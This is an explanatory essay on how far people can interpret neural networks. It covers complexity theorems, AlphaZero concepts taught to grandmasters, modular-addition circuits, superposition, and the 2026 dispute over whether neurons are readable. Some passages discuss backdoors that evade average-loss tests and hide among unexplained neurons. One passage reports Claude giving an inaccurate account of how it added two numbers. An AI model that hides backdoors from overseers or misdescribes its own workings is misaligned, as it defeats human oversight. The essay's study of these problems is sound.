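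*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how long it takes to find explanations for the decisions of three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. One kind of explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse a decision. Another is the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are.

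| Model | Smallest change | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Fast | Fast |
| Decision tree | Fast | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Harder still |

"Hard" here means that the task is one of the NP-complete problems, for which no known method is fast in every case. With 60 yes-or-no facts there are 2⁶⁰ possible applicants, and a computer that tried a million a second would need more than 36,000 years to try them all. The result for decision trees is surprising because a person can read a small tree from top to bottom. Evidently, some questions about a model can be hard to answer even when a person can follow each of its steps.

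Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked similar questions about a network's internals in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. A developer might want the smallest circuit that reproduces a certain behaviour, but even 100 neurons can form 2¹⁰⁰ sets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many such searches are hard, that they often stay hard for shallow networks or small circuits, and that accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help. Some weaker requests are easy. For example, a developer can quickly find a working circuit with at least one neuron it can't do without, by removing neurons one at a time until removing another would break the behaviour.

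These worst-case results show that any fast method would fail on some networks, if the field's usual assumptions are right, but training may rarely produce such networks. Finding the best short list of rules is also hard in general, yet the program that Angelino and colleagues used took about a minute to find a list for predicting rearrests and prove it was the best. But the theorem about feature attribution was also a worst-case result, and the methods it covers did little better than guessing when researchers tested them on networks trained in the ordinary way. Only experiments on trained networks can show which of these two cases a given task resembles.

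People can also ask for a less complete explanation. An applicant can't act on a change to 30 facts, and there are only 36,050 ways to change three or fewer of the 60, which the same computer could try in a fraction of a second. It would need about 36 years to prove that ten facts guarantee a refusal, because it would have to try all 2⁵⁰ combinations of the other fifty. But if it tries 1,000 of those combinations at random and the bank refuses every one, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% would lead to approval. That is enough for most purposes, but it isn't a guarantee, and a regulator should insist that the bank say so.

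### Concepts that people may not have

An explanation could be short and easy to find and still mean nothing to its readers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a machine uses with the concepts people have. Some are shared, such as "homeowner" in the loan network. Others are new to people, who could learn them with effort or a good explanation. They call a concept alien if it affects what the model does but nobody could translate it for people.

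Suppose a unit in the loan network responds to certain combinations of sixty figures and predicts repayment very well. Researchers study the applicants who activate it and find nothing they have in common. There may be a simple pattern that nobody has noticed, or the unit may mix several familiar patterns. It may also represent something real about borrowers that no human concept even roughly describes. Researchers could fail to name the unit in any of these cases, so it would be very difficult to show that its concept is alien to people.

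Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposing view explanatory optimism. The strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence in a suitable class, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form holds this for most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think research on the internals of networks needs at least the weak form to be true, since there would be little point in extracting a model's concepts if most of them made no sense to anyone. They don't argue that either form is true, and they invite others to prove or refute the view.

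Explanatory optimists draw an analogy with the universality of computers. Any general-purpose computer can run the programs of any other, given enough time and memory, and the physicist David Deutsch has argued that people are universal in a similar way when it comes to explanations. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a person can carry out a calculation without understanding it. Given enough time and paper, someone could work through every step of a neural network's calculation and learn that a photograph showed a dog, but still not understand how the network recognised it. Explanatory optimism requires people to be able to grasp the concepts in an explanation, and computational universality doesn't provide that ability.

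The principle is also hard to test because nobody has defined the class of intelligences it covers. If people failed to understand some future system, an optimist could reply that the system belonged to a higher class, or that people hadn't had enough time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the definitions are missing.

Some evidence suggests that machines and people arrive at the same concepts independently. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* calls it an open question how far networks learn concepts that people could understand, and cites a 2021 study of AlphaZero by McGrath and colleagues, who trained probes for a broad range of human chess concepts. They found evidence that AlphaZero had acquired human chess knowledge without ever seeing a human game. Perhaps chess itself favours certain ideas, such as king safety, whoever is playing. But the probes tested only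 for human concepts, so the study couldn't show how much else AlphaZero knew.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts missing from human play. They compared each candidate with records of human games to check that it was new, and discarded any that another network could not learn from examples. For each remaining concept, they collected chess positions in which it mattered.

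Four leading grandmasters first solved puzzles based on these positions without help. Then they studied the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and finally solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first.

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of an article by the journalist Grace Huckins, reports that Been Kim, one of the researchers, drew on theories of teaching. These included the "zone of proximal development", the range of things that learners can't yet do alone but can do with help. The players' comments suggested that they had some explicit understanding of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, though it is difficult to judge how complete it was.

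The study is encouraging because it shows that experts can learn from a network before anyone has put its knowledge into words. It is weaker evidence for explanatory optimism. Four players are too few for a reliable estimate of the gain, and some of it may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. The researchers had also discarded the concepts that another network couldn't learn from examples, and these may well have included alien concepts, if AlphaZero has any. A grandmaster who picks the right move more often may also have acquired a feel for the position without being able to say what they are responding to.

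Chess also suits this kind of teaching because a computer can supply any number of positions and grade every move. According to Newsroom America's summary, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably be dissatisfied if they couldn't fully explain their methods to colleagues. Similarly, a loan officer who trained on thousands of past cases might come to predict repayment as well as the network does, but a refused applicant would still be entitled to reasons.

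### Physics that nobody understands

Newsroom America reports that Mario Krenn, who applies AI to physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers will soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because physicists want to understand everything from first principles.

People may already be facing a limit like this. According to Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht*, an AI model has found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors, instruments that measure tiny ripples in space, but nobody understands why it works. Physicists can still calculate what the whole detector will do, because its parts obey known laws, and build it if the result is good. But they lack the idea behind the arrangement, which would let them improve the design or use the idea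 elsewhere.

In the Physics World feature *AI's black box problem*, Malone (2026) considers what happens if AI produces answers that people can't, or don't, understand. The difference between "can't" and "don't" matters a great deal. Physicists have often used a result for years before someone explained it, so a design that puzzles everyone today may be clear to students in ten years. Krenn thinks that tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

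People may stop trying to understand complex networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi fear that as machines do more of the world's research, people will by default live in a world built on knowledge that no human has. A company with a working design has little commercial reason to pay for an explanation of it, so people's understanding could fall further behind even if they could learn every concept involved.

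### Understanding part of a network

Scientists rarely have a complete account of what they study, but this seldom stops them from understanding it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody will ever list their positions. Yet a mechanic can predict how the pressure in a tyre will change on a hot day from a law relating four quantities. The law is inaccurate at extreme pressures and doesn't predict the path of any molecule, but it is still a good explanation of why the tyre is hard.

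Explanations of networks can work in the same way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing information-processing systems. For the distance network, the top level is the purpose, which is to find the distance between two numbers. The middle level is the method, in which two neurons take the difference in opposite directions and the network adds the results. The bottom level is the six weights. A user needs only the top level, but a developer who finds that one weight is 0.5 instead of 1 needs all three. With large networks, people know everything about the bottom level and very little about the other two.

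How much detail an explanation needs depends on what someone wants to do with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that people must also choose how to measure precision. A monitor that flags suspicious payments may work with only a rough account of what certain units represent, while a promise about what the network will never do requires a much more precise one. On this view, the theorems of Suzuki and Wang and of Rao rule out a kind of explanation that few people were asking for, and both papers favour explanations that are useful but incomplete.

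This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it assumes that networks have useful upper levels. The gas law works because the differences between molecules cancel out in a crowd. The units in a network needn't cancel out, and a backdoor can lie dormant in a million cases and decide the next one. Levels may also fail to connect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that physicists don't generally know whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from the physics of particles, and a developer might similarly understand hundreds of circuits without being able to say why a chatbot flatters its users. An agent built from a model, a search engine and a payment system adds another level, which an account of the model alone may not explain. (How much of real networks researchers have explained at any level is the subject of the next section.)

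A partial explanation is least useful when people want to know that something is absent. If a developer shows that the loan network penalises the gap between harvests, the bank can act on that, even if nobody understands the other 99% of the network. But finding faults this way, however many, cannot show that none remain.

However, people can sometimes prove that a network lacks a particular fault without having a complete explanation of it. Someone who had never noticed that the distance network computes a distance could still prove that its output is never negative, because the output is the sum of two numbers of the form max(0, a). Developers can sometimes build in such guarantees. If a network uses only neurons that compute max(0, a), and no weight on any path from the income figure to the score is negative, a higher income can never lower the score. The bank could verify this by checking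 the signs of the weights, without knowing what any neuron represents.

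## How much of a real network have researchers managed to explain?

Researchers have explained at least one trained network almost completely, but it is tiny and can only add. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer that had learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 30 is 17. They trained the network on about 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. It first memorised the answers to those pairs, and only much later in training did it begin getting the others right.

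### Addition by rotation

The network represents each number as a turn around a circle. At frequency k, the number a becomes a turn of k × a / 113 of the full circle, so adding two numbers means making one turn after the other. The network then gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The sum runs over the frequencies the network uses. A cosine is at most 1, and every term equals 1 when c is the right answer, so the right answer gets the highest score.

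A single frequency would be unreliable. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. With k = 52, the neighbour scores −0.97, but an answer off by 50 scores 0.998. If the network adds the scores from both frequencies, the right answer scores 2 and these two wrong answers each score less than 0.1. The main network in the study used five frequencies.

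Nanda and colleagues discovered this method, which nobody had designed, by studying the network's weights and activations. They then tested their explanation by removing frequencies. Removing one of the five made the network's answers worse, while removing all the other frequencies did no harm.

To combine two turns A and B, the network has to calculate cos(A + B) as cos A cos B − sin A sin B, but their account didn't make clear how its neurons multiply. Yip and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found an answer for a closely related kind of network. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve, and the total area gives the required product.

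### Grading an explanation by the proof it allows

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a strict way to grade explanations of a model. A good explanation should allow a short proof that the model is accurate.

Someone who doesn't know how the distance network works would have to run a million pairs of inputs to prove that it is right for all whole numbers from 0 to 999. Knowing how it works shortens the proof to two lines. When x1 is at least as large as x2, h2 is 0 and the output is x1 − x2. Otherwise, h1 is 0 and the output is x2 − x1.

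Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. They compared the length of each proof with the accuracy it could guarantee. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations led to better guarantees. A proof based on a persuasive but false explanation would fail or guarantee very little.

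Small effects that nobody has explained weaken what this method can prove, because a proof must cover the worst case, in which they all push the score the same way. Suppose 1,000 unexplained parts of a network can each shift a score by up to 0.01. If their effects are random, they will mostly cancel out and shift the score by about 0.3. But the proof must allow for a shift of 10, which could be enough to reverse any answer. Large networks have far more such parts, so proofs about them would usually guarantee nothing useful.

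### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

*The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that researchers first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, such as cats, but soon found that networks didn't work that way. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, these explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

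A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some neurons have to respond to several concepts.

Two neurons can store three concepts in this way. Suppose the network represents them by these pairs of activations:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
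|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Mortgage | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Violin | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later neuron multiplies each current activation by the matching number in that concept's pair, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. If the text is about a cat, the cat reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become 0. The network can therefore distinguish all three concepts, although the second neuron, viewed alone, rises for mortgages and falls for violins. The drawback is that concepts can interfere with each other when they occur together. If a text is about both mortgages and violins, the activations add up to −1 and 0, and each of the two readings is 0.5 instead of 1. Most pairs of concepts rarely occur together, so a network might gain a lot from this arrangement.

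If networks work like this, researchers should look for combinations of neurons, which sparse autoencoders are meant to find. Early results were promising. Anthropic scored the parts of a small language model from 0 to 14 for how well a person could interpret them. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the person couldn't guess what it stood for, while the median autoencoder unit scored 12.

### What autoencoders and circuit tracing left out

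Readable units are less useful if they leave out much of what the model does. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replaced one layer's activations with an autoencoder's copy, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders in several layers. Nanda replied that Bushnaq's claim seemed true, though converting the drop in performance into computing power was difficult, and that researchers didn't know how to judge the quality of autoencoders.

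Bushnaq also explained that many people had missed the problem because papers usually reported the rise in loss on a scale that made the damage look small. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements take the most training. *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated set of verses about the field, adds that autoencoders did worse than simple methods on AxBench, a benchmark for such tools.

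Anthropic used circuit tracing to produce some convincing explanations of real behaviour, which it described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the company's model Claude added 36 and 59, one set of units estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

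Anthropic reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even on short, simple prompts, they captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the result. The method also didn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw information from. The published examples are good evidence that researchers can explain some behaviour in a large model, but they come from the cases where the method worked.

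### The case for returning to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. He had earlier helped produce some of the best-known evidence for superposition, much of it from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, it also responds to flames and to V-shaped jets of water from fireboats, while round objects have the opposite effect. These other images are better evidence for the new explanation than the cats and cars, because it is easy to find something that cats and cars have in common after the fact.

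Cammarata tested superposition more directly by reducing one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons covered a broader version of a familiar concept. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had detected curves at different angles. This counts against superposition in that layer, because a network that stores unrelated concepts together when it runs out of room should have mixed them in those ten neurons. The result may not extend to language models, because an early layer of an image classifier deals mostly with simple shapes, while a language model has to store millions of facts that don't have an obvious broader version.

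Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata says the network's design is the main reason its later layers are hard to interpret. He reports that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret when the network has newer design features but the same size and training data.

For language models, Cammarata's evidence is more preliminary. In newer models a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and he calls each direction a pole. He estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. He says these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other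 voyages and steam engines.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things developed those responses in steps, each building on the last. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history helps explain why the neuron responds to all three, but someone who sees it active still has to find out which one activated it.

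Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed up with more systematic tests on a larger related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token (a word or part of a word). For every token, they silenced the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. By Bushnaq's reasoning, even a rise this small may equal the improvement gained from a fair amount of training.

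They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model read a description and a passage, and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text.
- A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation, token by token, where the neuron was strongly active. Putting these estimates into the network repaired 73% of the damage from silencing the neuron, counting only the damage that could be repaired.
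- A model used the description to write new text, which made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the easiest to misread. Passages that make a Colorado neuron fire are easy to tell apart from random text, since hardly any random text mentions Colorado. A passage about skiing in Utah would be a harder test. False positives can also outnumber correct detections when a neuron fires rarely. Suppose it fires in 1 passage in 1,000, and the predictions are right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Among a million passages, the predictions would correctly identify 950 of the 1,000 that make it fire, but would also wrongly include 49,950 that don't. The repair test is more impressive because the description has to be good enough to replace part of what the neuron does.

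Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions. But they found that most neurons have a single function, or one that matters far more than the others, at least when they are strongly active.

### Older objections to neurons

Shone and Dunlap tested three older objections to studying neurons, including the worry that a single neuron fires for unrelated inputs. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's calculation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John the Gospel writer. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. Looking at what it adds makes its effect clearer, although a developer who saw it active still wouldn't know which John it was responding to. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1%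 of the time or less.

Researchers had also found signs that models represent concepts differently in different layers, which would make it hard to follow a concept through the network. Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

The third objection was that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that they do, but found that the neurons involved usually stand for concepts related to the fact. A developer could therefore work out how the model recalls a fact, but would have to interpret many neurons to do so.

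### What the critics dispute

Cammarata's essay divided researchers. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he also thought the essay used the word "readable" too loosely.

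Nanda's earlier interview with 80,000 Hours helps explain this reaction. He wants researchers to study models as biologists study animals and find out whether there is reason for concern. He had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. A developer who can already detect a behaviour with a probe may not gain much from learning that the neurons behind it have clear names.

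Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they need not conflict. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 1.6 million in total. Even if researchers could name every neuron, they wouldn't know from the names alone which of the roughly 1.3 trillion pairs in which an earlier neuron might influence a later one matter, or when. Nobody has an agreed way to measure how much of a model's "inner workings" people understand, so Hilton's figure is best read as a judgement that most of this work remains.

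According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata has conceded that his findings are not a full solution and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. If they matter a great deal, researchers may need something like autoencoders after all.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used for its tests. People want to understand networks partly to anticipate what they will do in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions should also work on nonsense, on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The post also suggests a useful minimum standard, which is that an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

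Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire. This commercial interest is a good reason for people outside Goodfire to repeat the tests, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

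### More neurons in larger models

One outside study, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeated the test in which Tigges and colleagues silenced weak neurons, this time on 23 models with public weights. It measured how many neurons each model needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same happened in the other three families of dense models, which don't divide their neurons into experts. The last column below shows how long it would take to read a ten-word description of every neuron needed, at 250 words a minute:

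| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 9 to 190 hours |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 21 to 125 hours |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 30 to 70 hours |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 81 to 113 hours |

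The post also argues that Goodfire's 92.2% figure made its model look sparser than it is, because Goodfire left untouched a shared expert that is always active. Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons when the shared expert's neurons are counted, compared with 7.8% when they are left out. A better way of choosing neurons reduced the 18% to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent tidiness came from how the models sort tokens before they reach the neurons. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run that check on Goodfire's model and suspects the result might differ.

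These results are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main function, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. Even if every neuron in a large model were easy to understand, the model could still need 286,000 of them to produce its next word.

### Cutting the reading time

At 250 words per minute, reading 286,000 ten-word descriptions takes about 190 hours. That is nearly five working weeks for a single token, and an ordinary chatbot answer has several hundred tokens.

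The next token would take less time, because many of the same neurons would be active again. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and someone could read a description of every one in about 890 hours, or 22 working weeks. After that, they would have to remember all 1.3 million descriptions and look up only which neurons were active and how strongly.

Grouping similar neurons helps much more. If researchers sorted the 286,000 neurons into 500 groups and described each group in ten words, a person could read the result in 20 minutes. The average group would contain about 570 neurons, and its description would have to leave out most of the differences between them. A group labelled "bank accounts" might include a neuron that responds only to one account number, a detail that someone investigating a fraudulent payment would want to know.

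People can also ask how a network produces a single behaviour, such as matching verbs to their subjects. The circuit for this, described earlier, has about 100 neurons, so reading their descriptions takes four minutes. But the descriptions explain only that behaviour, and someone has to find the neurons first.

Most researchers now expect AI assistants to do much of the reading. An assistant could search the descriptions for anything about account numbers, follow the connections between neurons and report what it finds on one page. The person who reads that page depends on the assistant to have read the other 286,000 descriptions correctly. Tigges and colleagues have already used agents to study and describe neurons, and Cammarata imagines agents running experiments on a very large scale.

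### Checking the assistants

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that attributions, probes, autoencoders and even some experiments on a network's internals can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recall a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for chance matches.

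Agents could make this worse because they can try many explanations. Suppose a false description has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If an agent tries 20 false descriptions of the same neuron, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The agent should test its final description on text it hasn't seen. Researchers should also run the whole procedure on a network with random weights and report how often it produces a convincing description. Tigges and colleagues included a related check, comparing neurons with random directions in the model's activations.

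People can check a random sample of the descriptions themselves. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the descriptions are wrong. With 286,000 descriptions for a single token, that could still mean almost 2,860 mistakes. The mistakes may also be concentrated where they do the most harm. An investigation often depends on details, which were the weak point of the text descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced.

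A second AI model can check far more descriptions than a person can, but two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. It is safer to ask the assistant for claims that anyone can test by running the network. If the assistant describes a neuron as detecting Colorado, it can write a sentence that should activate the neuron strongly, and a person can check whether it does. The person doesn't need to trust the assistant or know how it came up with the sentence. This works well for single neurons, but a claim such as "the model was not trying to deceive the customer" is harder to test because no single run of the network would confirm it.

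### Naming parts, explaining behaviour and ruling out harm

The adding network shows that labelling neurons is not enough to explain a network. Researchers could have labelled most of its neurons "responds to frequency 52" or "responds to frequency 14", and these labels would have predicted when the neurons fired. But nobody would have known that the network was adding until someone worked out how the frequencies fit together.

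The 2026 studies mostly provide better names for parts of the network. They make it easier to look for explanations of behaviour, because developers can work with the model's own neurons instead of an autoencoder's imperfect copy. But researchers have explained only selected behaviours in large models, and nobody can calculate what share that is because the total number of behaviours is unknown.

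Ruling out harmful behaviour is harder still, because the usual tests measure averages. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, so the 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues called modest would be 0.058. Suppose the model also has a backdoor that affects one token in a million, and that silencing the neurons behind it raises the loss on that token by 10. The average loss would rise by 0.00001, which is 5,800 times smaller than the modest rise. Researchers could leave the backdoor out of their explanation and not be able to tell from the average loss.

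The small share of neurons that nobody understands could also matter. If 2% to 4% of the poles in Qwen3-32B remain unexplained, that is 65,000 to 130,000 poles, and a backdoor might need only a handful. It could also use neurons with harmless descriptions. For example, a neuron for "John" and a neuron for "password" might together do something that nobody would predict from their descriptions.

Proofs like those of Gross and colleagues can show that a fault won't occur on any input, but they work only for small networks and for faults that someone can define exactly. It is easy to write a formula for "the output is the largest number" but not for "the model never helps a fraudster." Nanda told 80,000 Hours that for large models he wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. Reading neurons could be one of them, particularly for finding faults that nobody has thought to look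 for.
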